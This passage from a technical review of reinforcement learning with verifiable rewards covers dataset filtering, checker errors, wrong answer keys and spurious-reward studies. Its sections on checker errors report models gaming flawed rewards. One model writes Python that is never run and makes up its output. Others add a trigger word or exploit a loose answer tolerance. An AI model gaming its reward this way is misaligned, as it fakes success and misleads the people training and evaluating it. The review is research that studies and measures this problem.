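Whole-number answers make lucky guesses less common but don't eliminate them. If a lucky guess is the only correct solution in a group of 16, it gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx +3.87$, so it has a large effect when it happens. A model can also guess better than chance, because small numbers such as 0, 1 and 2 are common answers and the wording of a problem may suggest one of them.

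Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, excludes multiple-choice, true/false and proof-based questions because a model can too easily reach the expected answer through wrong reasoning. For the remaining problems, the team asks a model to guess the answer without writing any reasoning, and removes a problem if any of eight guesses is right. They found that eight guesses were enough to remove most of the problems that were easy to exploit.

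By the formula above, a test with eight guesses will catch about 90% of problems where each guess has a 25% chance of being right, but only about a third of problems where the chance is 5%. The test therefore works best on the most guessable problems. It will also remove some sound problems that the model has memorized or can solve without written reasoning.

### What the filters removed

Albalak and colleagues started with 643,374 problems from existing collections. Cleaning up each source, mainly by removing duplicates and solutions without exactly one boxed answer, left 463,426. They then ran another round of filters on everything that remained. The main ones matched these numbers of problems:

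| Filter | Problems matched |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 117,018 |
| Several parts, each with its own answer | 87,984 |
| Proof | 40,509 |
| Near-duplicate of another problem | 27,952 |
| Yes/no | 5,375 |
| True/false | 949 |

Some problems matched more than one filter, so the total of 233,907 is less than the sum of the column. About 204,000 of the original problems, or 32%, remained.

Filtering for answers that a program can check reduced the number of problems and, in this case, shifted the mix toward routine calculation. Only 22% of the 150,563 problems from an olympiad collection passed the filters, compared with 54% of those from a collection of machine-written school word problems. The olympiad collection had supplied three quarters of the proof problems.

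These counts overstate how much mathematics is unsuitable, because Albalak and colleagues deliberately made the filters stricter than necessary. For example, their text patterns for multi-part questions flagged about 14,000 more of the school word problems than a language model did. A program could also score a multi-part question by checking each answer, but the researchers left these questions out because it is unclear how much reward a partly correct response should get.

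They recovered many of the multiple-choice questions by having a language model remove the options and ask for the answer directly. Further passes checked that each new question made sense on its own and that no information had changed. After another test of whether models could solve the rewritten problems, they added 47,010 of them to the set, bringing the total to 251,122. Some questions can't be rewritten this way because they depend on their options, such as "Which of these four functions is continuous?"

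Later teams mostly exclude the same kinds of problems, though their exact criteria differ. *DeepVision-103K* removes questions containing words such as "prove", "explain" or "describe", along with questions that have several answers. That left 880,000 problems, which filters for difficulty and correctness cut to 77,000. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) starts with roughly 20,000 problems from competition books and puzzle sites and keeps 4,325. It excludes proofs, answers without a stable format, and any problem that a strong model solved in at least six of eight attempts. It sets no minimum solve rate, so problems the strong model never solved can stay in, whereas *DeepVision-103K* would drop them.

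YSS and colleagues kept only problems whose answers were written as plain whole numbers, decimals or simple fractions, which left 21,251 problems. They excluded problems even when the answer was just a fraction written in LaTeX. Of the remaining problems, 2,978 were multiple-choice questions with numerical answers, which are easy to check but can also be easy to guess.

A strict difficulty filter can shift the mix back towards advanced mathematics. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) takes DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 difficult problems, and keeps the 5,399 with a difficulty rating of at least 8.5 out of 10. The filtered set has a larger share of abstract algebra, topology and differential geometry, and a smaller share of standard calculus.

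Microsoft AI rewrites multiple-choice and proof questions instead of discarding them. It rewrites each question three times and drops it if the versions don't agree. The resulting set has more than 5 million problems, although it covers the sciences and engineering as well as mathematics.

### Changing the question to get a whole number

Rewriting questions can also remove the need to compare formulas. Yu and colleagues had a language model change questions so that every answer became a whole number. If the original answer has the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, for example, the new question asks for $a+b+c$. After selecting and converting problems, they had a training set of 17,000.

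One of their own examples shows what can go wrong. The problem asks for the smallest possible $x$ if

$$x^2 + y^2 - 22x - 16y + 113 = 0.$$

Completing the squares gives $(x-11)^2 + (y-8)^2 = 72$, a circle with radius $\sqrt{72} = 6\sqrt{2}$. The smallest $x$ is therefore $11 - 6\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.5. The original answer printed with the problem, $11 - 2\sqrt{6}$ or about 6.1, is wrong. In the new question, the answer has the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and the model must give $k+m+n$. Since $11+2+6$ and $11+6+2$ are both 19, the converted reference answer is right by accident. A model that swaps the 2 and the 6 would also score 1.

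The conversion also makes the answer ambiguous. The same length can be written as $6\sqrt{2}$, $3\sqrt{8}$ or $\sqrt{72}$, which would make the requested sum 19, 22 or 84. The new question requires only that $k$, $m$ and $n$ be integers, so the model has to follow the usual convention of taking as much as possible out of the root. The new wording also reveals that the answer contains a square root.

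*SBSC* (2025) avoids the ambiguity when it converts a problem whose answer is the probability 1/5. It asks for $m+n$, where $m/n$ is the answer in lowest terms, so the only correct response is 6. Conversion worded this carefully probably prevents more errors than it causes. Yu and colleagues compared changes to their algorithm one by one but did not include the conversion, so their results don't show whether it reduces errors overall.

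### Changing a proof into a calculation

A proof has no final answer, but the theorem it proves may contain one. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, a benchmark of 321 university-level problems, use this to turn proof problems into calculations. In one of them, a walker starts at 0 and repeatedly steps up by 1 with probability $p \neq 1/2$, or down by 1 otherwise. The walk stops when it first reaches $a$ or $b$, where $a$ is a negative whole number and $b$ a positive one. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps and write $r$ for $(1-p)/p$. The original task is to prove a formula for the average of $\tau$, which can be rearranged as

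$$\mathbb{E}\tau = \frac{1}{2p-1}\left(b - (b-a)\,\frac{1-r^b}{r^a-r^b}\right).$$

The new task is to compute $\mathbb{E}\tau$. The formula in the theorem becomes the reference answer.

A solution can use two averages. Each step moves the walker by $2p-1$ on average, so the expected final position is $(2p-1)\,\mathbb{E}\tau$. And $r$ raised to the power of the walker's position has a constant expected value of 1, which makes the probability of stopping at $a$

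$$P_a = \frac{1-r^b}{r^a-r^b}.$$

The expected final position is also $aP_a + b(1-P_a)$. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by $2p-1$ gives the formula.

A complete proof must also explain why these averages, which hold after any fixed number of steps, still hold at a random stopping time. They do here because the walker stays between $a$ and $b$ and the expected time is finite. For a walk with $p = 1/2$ that stops only on reaching 1, assuming that the averages still hold would give an expected final position of 0, although the final position is always 1. A person marking the proof would look for this justification, but the exact-match reward is the same with or without it.

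The new answer is still a formula that a model could write in many ways. Choosing numbers solves that, but loses more of the original problem. With $p = 2/3$, $a = -1$ and $b = 2$, the answer is 15/7. If $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the expected numbers of remaining steps from positions 0 and 1, then

$$E_0 = 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}E_1, \qquad E_1 = 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}E_0,$$

and solving these two equations gives $E_0 = 15/7$. That is a perfectly good solution, but it doesn't need the general theorem. A model with access to code could even simulate the walk, get about 2.143, and guess the fraction.

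Other rewrites keep almost nothing of the original problem. *RIMO* suggests that a proof that several circles meet at one point could become a question about how many points they have in common. It describes such changes as preserving the logic and difficulty of the original, which is hard to believe here, since 1 is the obvious guess. In its better example, a problem that asks for every triple of integers with some property becomes a question about the sum of all their entries. The model then has to find all the triples, though it can search small numbers without proving that there are no others.

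*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) tests prompts that tell a model to show why its answer is the only possible one, or to mark which key steps it derived and which it guessed. An exact-match reward depends only on the final answer, so it can't by itself train a model to do either.

Converted proofs can still make up a large part of a data set. In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) collected 540,000 problems from an online forum, including 260,000 converted proofs. These had no extracted reference answers, so the team treated the most common answer among solutions from two other models as correct. Such an answer, used in training as if it were correct although nobody has confirmed it, is called a pseudo-label. The team used the pseudo-labels to filter solutions for distillation, but using them as rewards would raise the same doubt about whether the reference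 is right.

### Problems that matching can't score

Multiple-choice and multi-part questions are often suitable after some rewriting. Four other groups cause more basic trouble:

| Group | Example | Why matching fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with many written forms | Describe all whole numbers with a given property. | A checker may not recognize a correct description that differs from the stored one. |
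| Answers nobody knows | Find a constant for which mathematicians have only upper and lower bounds. | There is no reference answer to compare with. |
| Problems with many valid answers | Find a counterexample to a false conjecture. | A valid answer can differ from the stored one in substance, not just in wording. |
| Proofs | Show that there are infinitely many primes. | There is no final answer, and the same theorem can have very different proofs. |

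The first group includes problems that look ordinary. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) excludes olympiad problems whose answers describe a family of solutions, such as all positive integers whose prime factors leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. A model could correctly describe the same family by saying that each prime factor is one more than a multiple of 4, but a rule-based checker would have to interpret that wording to mark the answer correct.

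Some problems belong to more than one group. For example, an open problem that asks for an object with a certain property has no known answer and may have many valid ones, but a program can sometimes check whether a proposed object has the property. Grading a proof requires examining the argument itself.

The second group may become more important as models improve. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that reliable reference answers become increasingly hard to obtain once models match or surpass human experts in a field. The difficulty condition adds to the problem, because a very strong model always solves the questions with well-established answers and so gets no signal from them. The questions it could still learn from are increasingly ones that people can't answer either.

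## What happens to training when the checker makes mistakes?

Training makes the model less likely to produce correct solutions that the checker rejects and more likely to produce wrong ones that it accepts. The damage depends partly on how often the checker makes mistakes, but more on whether the mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn.

### How random errors weaken the signal

The false positive rate $\rho^+$ is the probability that an incorrect solution scores 1, and the false negative rate $\rho^-$ is the probability that a correct one scores 0. Suppose first that errors are random, meaning that these two probabilities are the same for every problem and every way of writing a solution. A correct solution then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average, and an incorrect one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

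$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

which statisticians call Youden's index.

If a share $q$ of the solutions is correct, the mean reward is $q(1-\rho^-) + (1-q)\rho^+$, which equals $\rho^+ + Jq$. GRPO subtracts this mean from each reward, leaving an average of $J(1-q)$ for correct solutions and $-Jq$ for incorrect ones. With a perfect checker, these averages would be $1-q$ and $-q$, so random errors multiply the signal by $J$.

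Take a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 30%, so that $J = 0.6$, and a model that solves a problem a quarter of the time. Correct solutions earn 0.7 on average, incorrect ones earn 0.1, and the mean is 0.25. After subtraction, correct solutions stand at +0.45 instead of +0.75, and incorrect ones at −0.15 instead of −0.25. The average update points the same way but is only 60% as large. (Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor, which depends on the mean reward. Here the mean is 0.25 with or without the errors, so nothing changes.)

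At $J = 0$, correct and incorrect solutions receive the same reward on average. This happens when the checker accepts solutions at random, whether by tossing a coin or by accepting 20% of them. Training on such rewards cannot teach the model to prefer correct solutions. If $J$ is negative, incorrect solutions receive more reward on average than correct ones, and training makes the model worse.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested how checker mistakes affect training on Python programming problems, where the reward comes from running the program on test cases. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with random errors added to the rewards. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

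| False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow $J$ closely, but the two rows with $J = 0.3$ differ, and false positives do more harm. One likely reason is that GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. At 13% accuracy, the checker with only false negatives rewards about 4% of solutions, which gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.19. The checker with only false positives rewards about 74%, which gives roughly 0.44 and therefore smaller advantages.

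Rad and colleagues also predict that random errors with $J$ above 0 only slow training, so that the model eventually gets as good as it would have with a perfect checker. Their runs stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to confirm this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that, for two small Qwen models on GSM8K, the accuracy gap persisted even with many more sampled solutions per problem, though sampling more solutions isn't quite the same as training for longer. Rad and colleagues' own analysis gives a reason for a lasting gap when training includes the penalty for moving away from a reference model. The model then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller $J$ moves that point closer to the reference model.

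### How much random error can a model tolerate?

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate checker errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards on a random share of them, so that every correct solution to a chosen problem scored 0 and every incorrect one scored 1. With 40% of problems flipped, which makes $J$ 0.2, accuracy on the MATH-500 test still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% flipped, which makes $J$ 0, training failed.

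Another of their experiments makes this less impressive. They rewarded the same model for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers, and it peaked at 70.2%. (It later got worse because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer.) So most of the rise from 5% didn't depend on correct marking. If the phrase reward shows what the model could reach without correct marking, then correct marking added less than 6 points, and the flips removed nearly 4 of them. Even random rewards have raised MATH-500 scores for a related model, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model learned from noisy marks.

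Tolerance for checker errors also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 30% of problems, although $J$ was 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower progress. Lv and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning, but $J$ doesn't account for a model's ability, so it can't predict where a particular model will break down.

The harm from checker errors also depends on how they are spread. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping the rewards of individual solutions should do less harm than flipping those of a problem's whole group of solutions. Gupta and Joshi report a study on programming tasks that found the opposite. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual solutions lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If all eight solutions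 in a group are wrong, flipping the whole group changes every reward from 0 to 1, and every advantage stays at 0. Flipping only one reward gives that solution an advantage of +2.65, so training reinforces an arbitrary wrong solution when the group should have had no effect.

The largest losses from random flips in their survey come from *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which reports losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Its runs had a fixed length and a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but lacked the clipping that normally limits each update. Restoring the clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the training setup may have caused some of the loss.

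### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real checkers make errors that are systematic rather than random, meaning that they depend on the problem or on what the model writes. A program that can't read a certain notation fails on it every time, and one with a loose tolerance always accepts near misses. A model can learn to write text that triggers such errors, which would be impossible if they were random.

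In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied checker errors using sums that a program can mark perfectly, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added one flaw at a time to the perfect checker and trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, sampling four solutions per problem. They also kept the original checker so they could measure true accuracy as well as the reward. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the test problems.

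| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects any output containing a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

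Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The models learned to stop using the LaTeX marker and then improved as usual. In a more extreme version, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so almost every correct answer scored 0 at first. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then got better at the sums, though much later than with a perfect checker. But a model can't work around a checker that rejects every answer to one type of problem, because it gets no signal on that type.

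Systematic false positives did much more harm. With the 10% tolerance, nearly every solution scored 1 after about 50 steps. All the advantages in a group were then 0, so accuracy stopped rising well below what the model could have reached. The keyword "Certainly" led to a similar plateau. The model began its responses with the word and mostly still did the sum correctly, but it no longer got any extra reward for doing so.

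Rewarding the keyword "python" caused a collapse because it trained the model to write Python code, which was never run, and make up the output instead of doing the arithmetic. For the sum above, one response ended in −33.054, when the correct answer is 79.637.

The tolerance result is the most relevant to ordinary answer checkers. Egashira and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, with a range of tolerances. Its accuracy collapsed at every setting except the narrowest, one part in 10,000, where it stalled. Xin found the same tolerance in a three-step checker. The effect is probably weaker on typical mathematics problems, where a wrong method rarely gives an answer so close to the right one, but long decimal calculations are vulnerable to it.

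### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

In these experiments, a developer could not have told whether a checker was accurate enough by measuring its error rate before training. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse from flaws that produced very few false positives at the start. They also changed a tolerance that accepted answers on both sides of the true value so that it accepted them on only one side. This halved the range of wrong answers that could score 1 and lowered the initial error rate, yet accuracy ended up lower, probably because the rewards now pushed the model to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

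To find out what did matter, they planted about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. For each phrase $t$, they calculated its conditional advantage before training,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of solutions containing the phrase and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that solution $y$ would get from a perfect checker. A positive value means that solutions with the phrase are correct more often than the others in their group. Four of the phrases show the range of outcomes:

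| Phrase that earned a reward | Share of solutions at the start | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. These phrases appear in sound reasoning, so the model used them increasingly often and still did the math fairly well. "Reason step by" was common at the start and appeared with bad solutions, and the model ended up repeatedly copying out its instructions without giving an answer. "Let me verify" appeared with equally bad solutions but was rarer, and it did almost no harm.

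A simple calculation suggests why the trigger's frequency can matter so much. A solution with the trigger always earns a reward of 1. A solution without it earns, on average, the model's current accuracy, which is about 0.2 at the start, so the trigger adds 0.8. Once solutions without the trigger are right 90% of the time, it adds only 0.1. A common trigger spreads while this advantage is large, but a rare one may still be rare when the advantage has almost gone.

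The same reasoning fits the results when the "python" flaw worked only some of the time. If it works half the time, a response with made-up output earns about 0.5 on average, and ordinary arithmetic soon earns more. The models didn't exploit the flaw in that case, and training was almost normal. When the flaw worked 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy first fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps. If the flaw works every time, ordinary arithmetic can never earn more than made-up output.

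The outcome also depends on what the model tends to write. The instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the word "python" in training, so the worst flaw in the table had no effect on it.

Some systematic false positives don't teach the model a general trick. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks, with rewards either from the original tests, about three per task, or from about a hundred extra tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points, and the share of wrong programs that earned a reward didn't grow during training. A wrong program that passes three tests on one task is usually useless on another, which probably explains why the errors didn't spread as "python" did.

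Using a perfect checker on some training steps can prevent much of the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, the plateaus mostly turned into delays. To prevent the "python" collapse, they needed it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Most projects couldn't copy this remedy exactly, because a team that could afford a perfect checker would use it on every step.

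### When the reference answer is wrong

Even a checker that compares answers perfectly will give wrong rewards if the answer key is wrong. Suppose the key lists 13 for the path problem, where the correct answer is 12, and the model writes eight solutions, of which two end in 12, four in 13 and two in other numbers. The four that end in 13 each get an advantage of +1, and the other four, including both correct ones, get −1. If the key listed 731 instead, all eight would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

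A wrong key has a false negative rate of 100% on its problem, and its false positive rate is the share $f$ of the model's incorrect solutions that match the key. So $J = 1 - f - 1 = -f$, which is $-2/3$ for the key with 13 and 0 for the key with 731. A wrong key does the most harm when its answer is a mistake the model already tends to make. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the more general point that a wrong label affects training only if the model can produce solutions that match it.

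Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested keys made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own wrong answers, starting with a set that other researchers had built. A model trained on that set had come within 5 points of one trained on correct answers, which suggested that the key hardly mattered. But 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the original comparison had missed a match. Zhu and Kang removed these, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

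The same model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another contest, when trained on the cleaned set than when trained on correct answers. Mixing correct and wrong answers in the key gave intermediate results, with an average loss of 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and 9.8 when all were. Training on the fully wrong key still raised single-attempt accuracy, but no more than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box. When the model had several attempts per problem, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

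The average reward during training was about two and a half times as high with the wrong keys as with the correct ones, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the run with the wrong keys was going better. The model already favored the wrong answers in those keys, so it matched them easily, and its outputs became less varied sooner.

Errors of this kind are worse than random checker errors because they are consistent. If errors are random and $J$ is positive, the correct answer to every problem still earns more than the wrong ones on average, and further training can average out the noise. If the key is wrong, the correct answer to that problem never earns anything. But a given percentage of wrong keys doesn't always lower accuracy more than the same percentage of flips, because a flip rewards every wrong answer to a problem, whereas a wrong key rewards only one. Lv and colleagues'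 training failed when rewards were flipped on half the problems. With half the keys wrong, the methods that Zhu and Kang tried ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys.

One of Zhu and Kang's results doesn't fit this account. Training with keys made of random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. These keys should have been almost harmless, since the model would rarely match them. The rare matches may be the cause. A lone accidental match, like a lucky guess, gets a large advantage, and the other problems provided no useful signal to outweigh it. Zhu and Kang didn't test this explanation.

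People's mistakes also matter. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a data set for turning questions into database queries and corrected 62% of them. Models trained on the corrected examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than models trained on the originals. Published mathematics keys probably contain far fewer errors, but the result shows the value of checking a small set by hand.

### Correcting for known error rates

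If errors are random and a team knows how often they happen, it can adjust for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces the checker's score $\tilde r$ with one that is right on average. The standard formula for such a score is

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}.$$

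With the earlier error rates of 10% and 30%, a score of 1 becomes 1.5 and a score of 0 becomes about −0.17. A correct solution then averages $0.7 \times 1.5 - 0.3 \times 0.17 \approx 1$, and an incorrect one averages $0.1 \times 1.5 - 0.9 \times 0.17 \approx 0$, as they would with a perfect checker. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) had already used such an unbiased estimate to train other reinforcement-learning agents.

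The formula divides by $J$, so when $J$ is small it magnifies the random variation along with the signal. It also has no effect if applied to the rewards before GRPO processes them, because subtracting one constant and dividing by another leaves the group-relative advantages unchanged. The correction has to be applied after GRPO computes those advantages, and Egashira and colleagues point out that it then amounts to a change in the learning rate.

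The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. If that rate is 30%, the correction weights the update by +0.3 for every accepted solution and −0.7 for every rejected one. Correct solutions then get an average weight of $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0$, whatever the false positive rate is. Incorrect solutions average −0.6 if the false positive rate is 10%, so training moves probability from them to the correct ones. The false positive rate changes the size of the update but not its direction, as long as $J$ is positive.

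The forward correction suits rule-based checkers, which mostly make false negatives. A team can estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Cai and colleagues planted false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised average accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With a checker's natural errors, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

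Neither correction can repair a wrong answer key. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates for a set with half its keys wrong, and it did no better than ordinary GRPO. DAPO and three other variants didn't consistently help either. The correction assumes the same error rates on every problem, but $J$ is 1 on the problems with correct keys and zero or negative on the rest. One adjustment for the whole set can't reverse the direction of the update on only the problems with wrong keys, and a team that knew which ones they were could fix or drop them. No one has tested these corrections on false positives that a model can learn to trigger, where the error rate changes as the model learns.

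### Why the studies seem to disagree

Lv and colleagues conclude that models are robust to noisy rewards, while Zhu and Kang conclude that noisy data is destructive. In an October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi argue that most such conflicts disappear once one accounts for the kind of error each team studied. Lv and colleagues flipped rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang used wrong answers that the model already favored. The formula predicts the failure at 50% flips, where $J = 0$. The heavy losses in *Noise-corrected GRPO* are compatible with Rad and colleagues' prediction that noise only causes a delay, because that prediction assumes no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

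Their main conclusion is that a model's ability to find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error occurs at first. The controlled experiments support this well, but the wider evidence comes mostly from one model family. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and Llama's collapse at 30% flips suggests that results from Qwen may not generalize.

The most common errors in exact-match rewards are false negatives, which are fairly benign. They slow learning and can lower final accuracy somewhat, but they seldom teach a model to pursue something other than correct answers. Loose tolerances and wrong keys deserve more attention than their frequency alone would justify. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own solutions at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of accuracy alongside the reward.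 Researchers have no equivalent of $J$ for errors that a model can learn to trigger, so a team can't yet calculate in advance whether a particular flaw will cause a delay, a plateau or a collapse.

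## Does a rising score mean better reasoning?

Researchers usually judge RLVR by how much a model's final-answer accuracy rises on a benchmark. Even with a sound checker and answer key, a rise can be misleading. The reward may have contributed little to the gain, the model may only have become more consistent on problems it could already solve, and some of the correct answers may come from bad reasoning.

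### Did the reward cause the gain?

One way to test whether a rising score means better reasoning is to train the same model with a reward that carries no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They trained it using GRPO with several different rewards.

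| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| A wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss for each solution) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

A coin toss has $J = 0$, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from true rewards.

Rewards assigned by coin toss helped Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse. The gain also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, the Qwen model improved by 10.2 points with coin-toss rewards and 15.3 with true rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, the true reward was clearly ahead, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

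Nearly all the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model, so many published gains could have the same source. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods. One trains on a single problem, and the other uses the model's most common answers as the answer key. Both methods worked on Qwen models and mostly failed on others.

Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers, including this one, against official or standardized results for the same models. Most of the papers gave the untrained model a lower score. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a blog commentary on the paper, puts the difference here at about 15 points, 64.3% instead of 49.4%. Measured from 64.3%, the coin toss would have added 6.5 points and the true reward 14.2. (This assumes that the trained models wouldn't also have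 scored higher in the better setup.)

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a likely cause. The untrained model scores much lower when each problem is put in the official chat template, a fixed dialogue format it didn't see in pretraining. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back up to the score it had without the template before training.

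### Habits, memory or strength

Shao and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to a side effect of clipping, the limit that GRPO puts on each update. With random rewards, increases and decreases in a token's probability cancel out on average, as long as clipping doesn't interfere. If $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a positive advantage no longer raises a token's probability once updates have pushed it above 1.2 times its value at sampling, but a negative advantage still lowers it. Below 0.8 times that value, negative advantages have no effect, but positive ones still raise the probability.

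For a token with probability 0.5, the two limits are 0.6 and 0.4, and clipping pushes the probability back from both. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push the probability back up from 0.68. Over many updates, clipping therefore favors whatever the model was already likely to write.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although no program ran the code and the model had to generate the output itself. It answered correctly in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with coin-toss rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training, but the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Even rewarding only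 the word "python" helped the Qwen2.5-Math models, although the same reward had destroyed accuracy on long decimal sums in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

The model's habit of writing Python doesn't explain all of the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, rewarding any boxed answer no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still raised scores on MATH-500, and rewarding correct answers still worked too. When correct answers were rewarded with or without code, the share of responses containing code rose at first, then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. This suggests that the model was learning more than the habit of writing code.

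Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. In their coin-toss runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved with clipping turned off. They calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This ratio may understate clipping's effect, because the ordinary part averages out over many coin tosses, while a small effect that always favors the same tokens can add up. The runs without clipping are better evidence, but Shao and colleagues found that accuracy in such runs could rise or fall by chance. Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation in their February 2026 revision, but added that gains from coin-toss rewards need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

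Wu and colleagues think Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. Qwen2.5-7B, the related general model, was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks when $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and correctly answered 7. On LiveMathBench, a benchmark released in 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems.

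This is strong evidence of contamination, meaning that test problems were in the training data. To test whether contamination explains the gains, Wu and colleagues trained on newly generated arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that spurious rewards switch Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

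But the new problems also differed from MATH-500 in the form of their answers. These were long decimals that the model almost never matched exactly, so Wu and colleagues had to replace the exact-match reward with one that gives partial credit for close answers. A habit that helps on competition problems might not help on these. Shao and colleagues also note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when someone changes the numbers in a familiar problem, which it couldn't do by recalling the answer alone.

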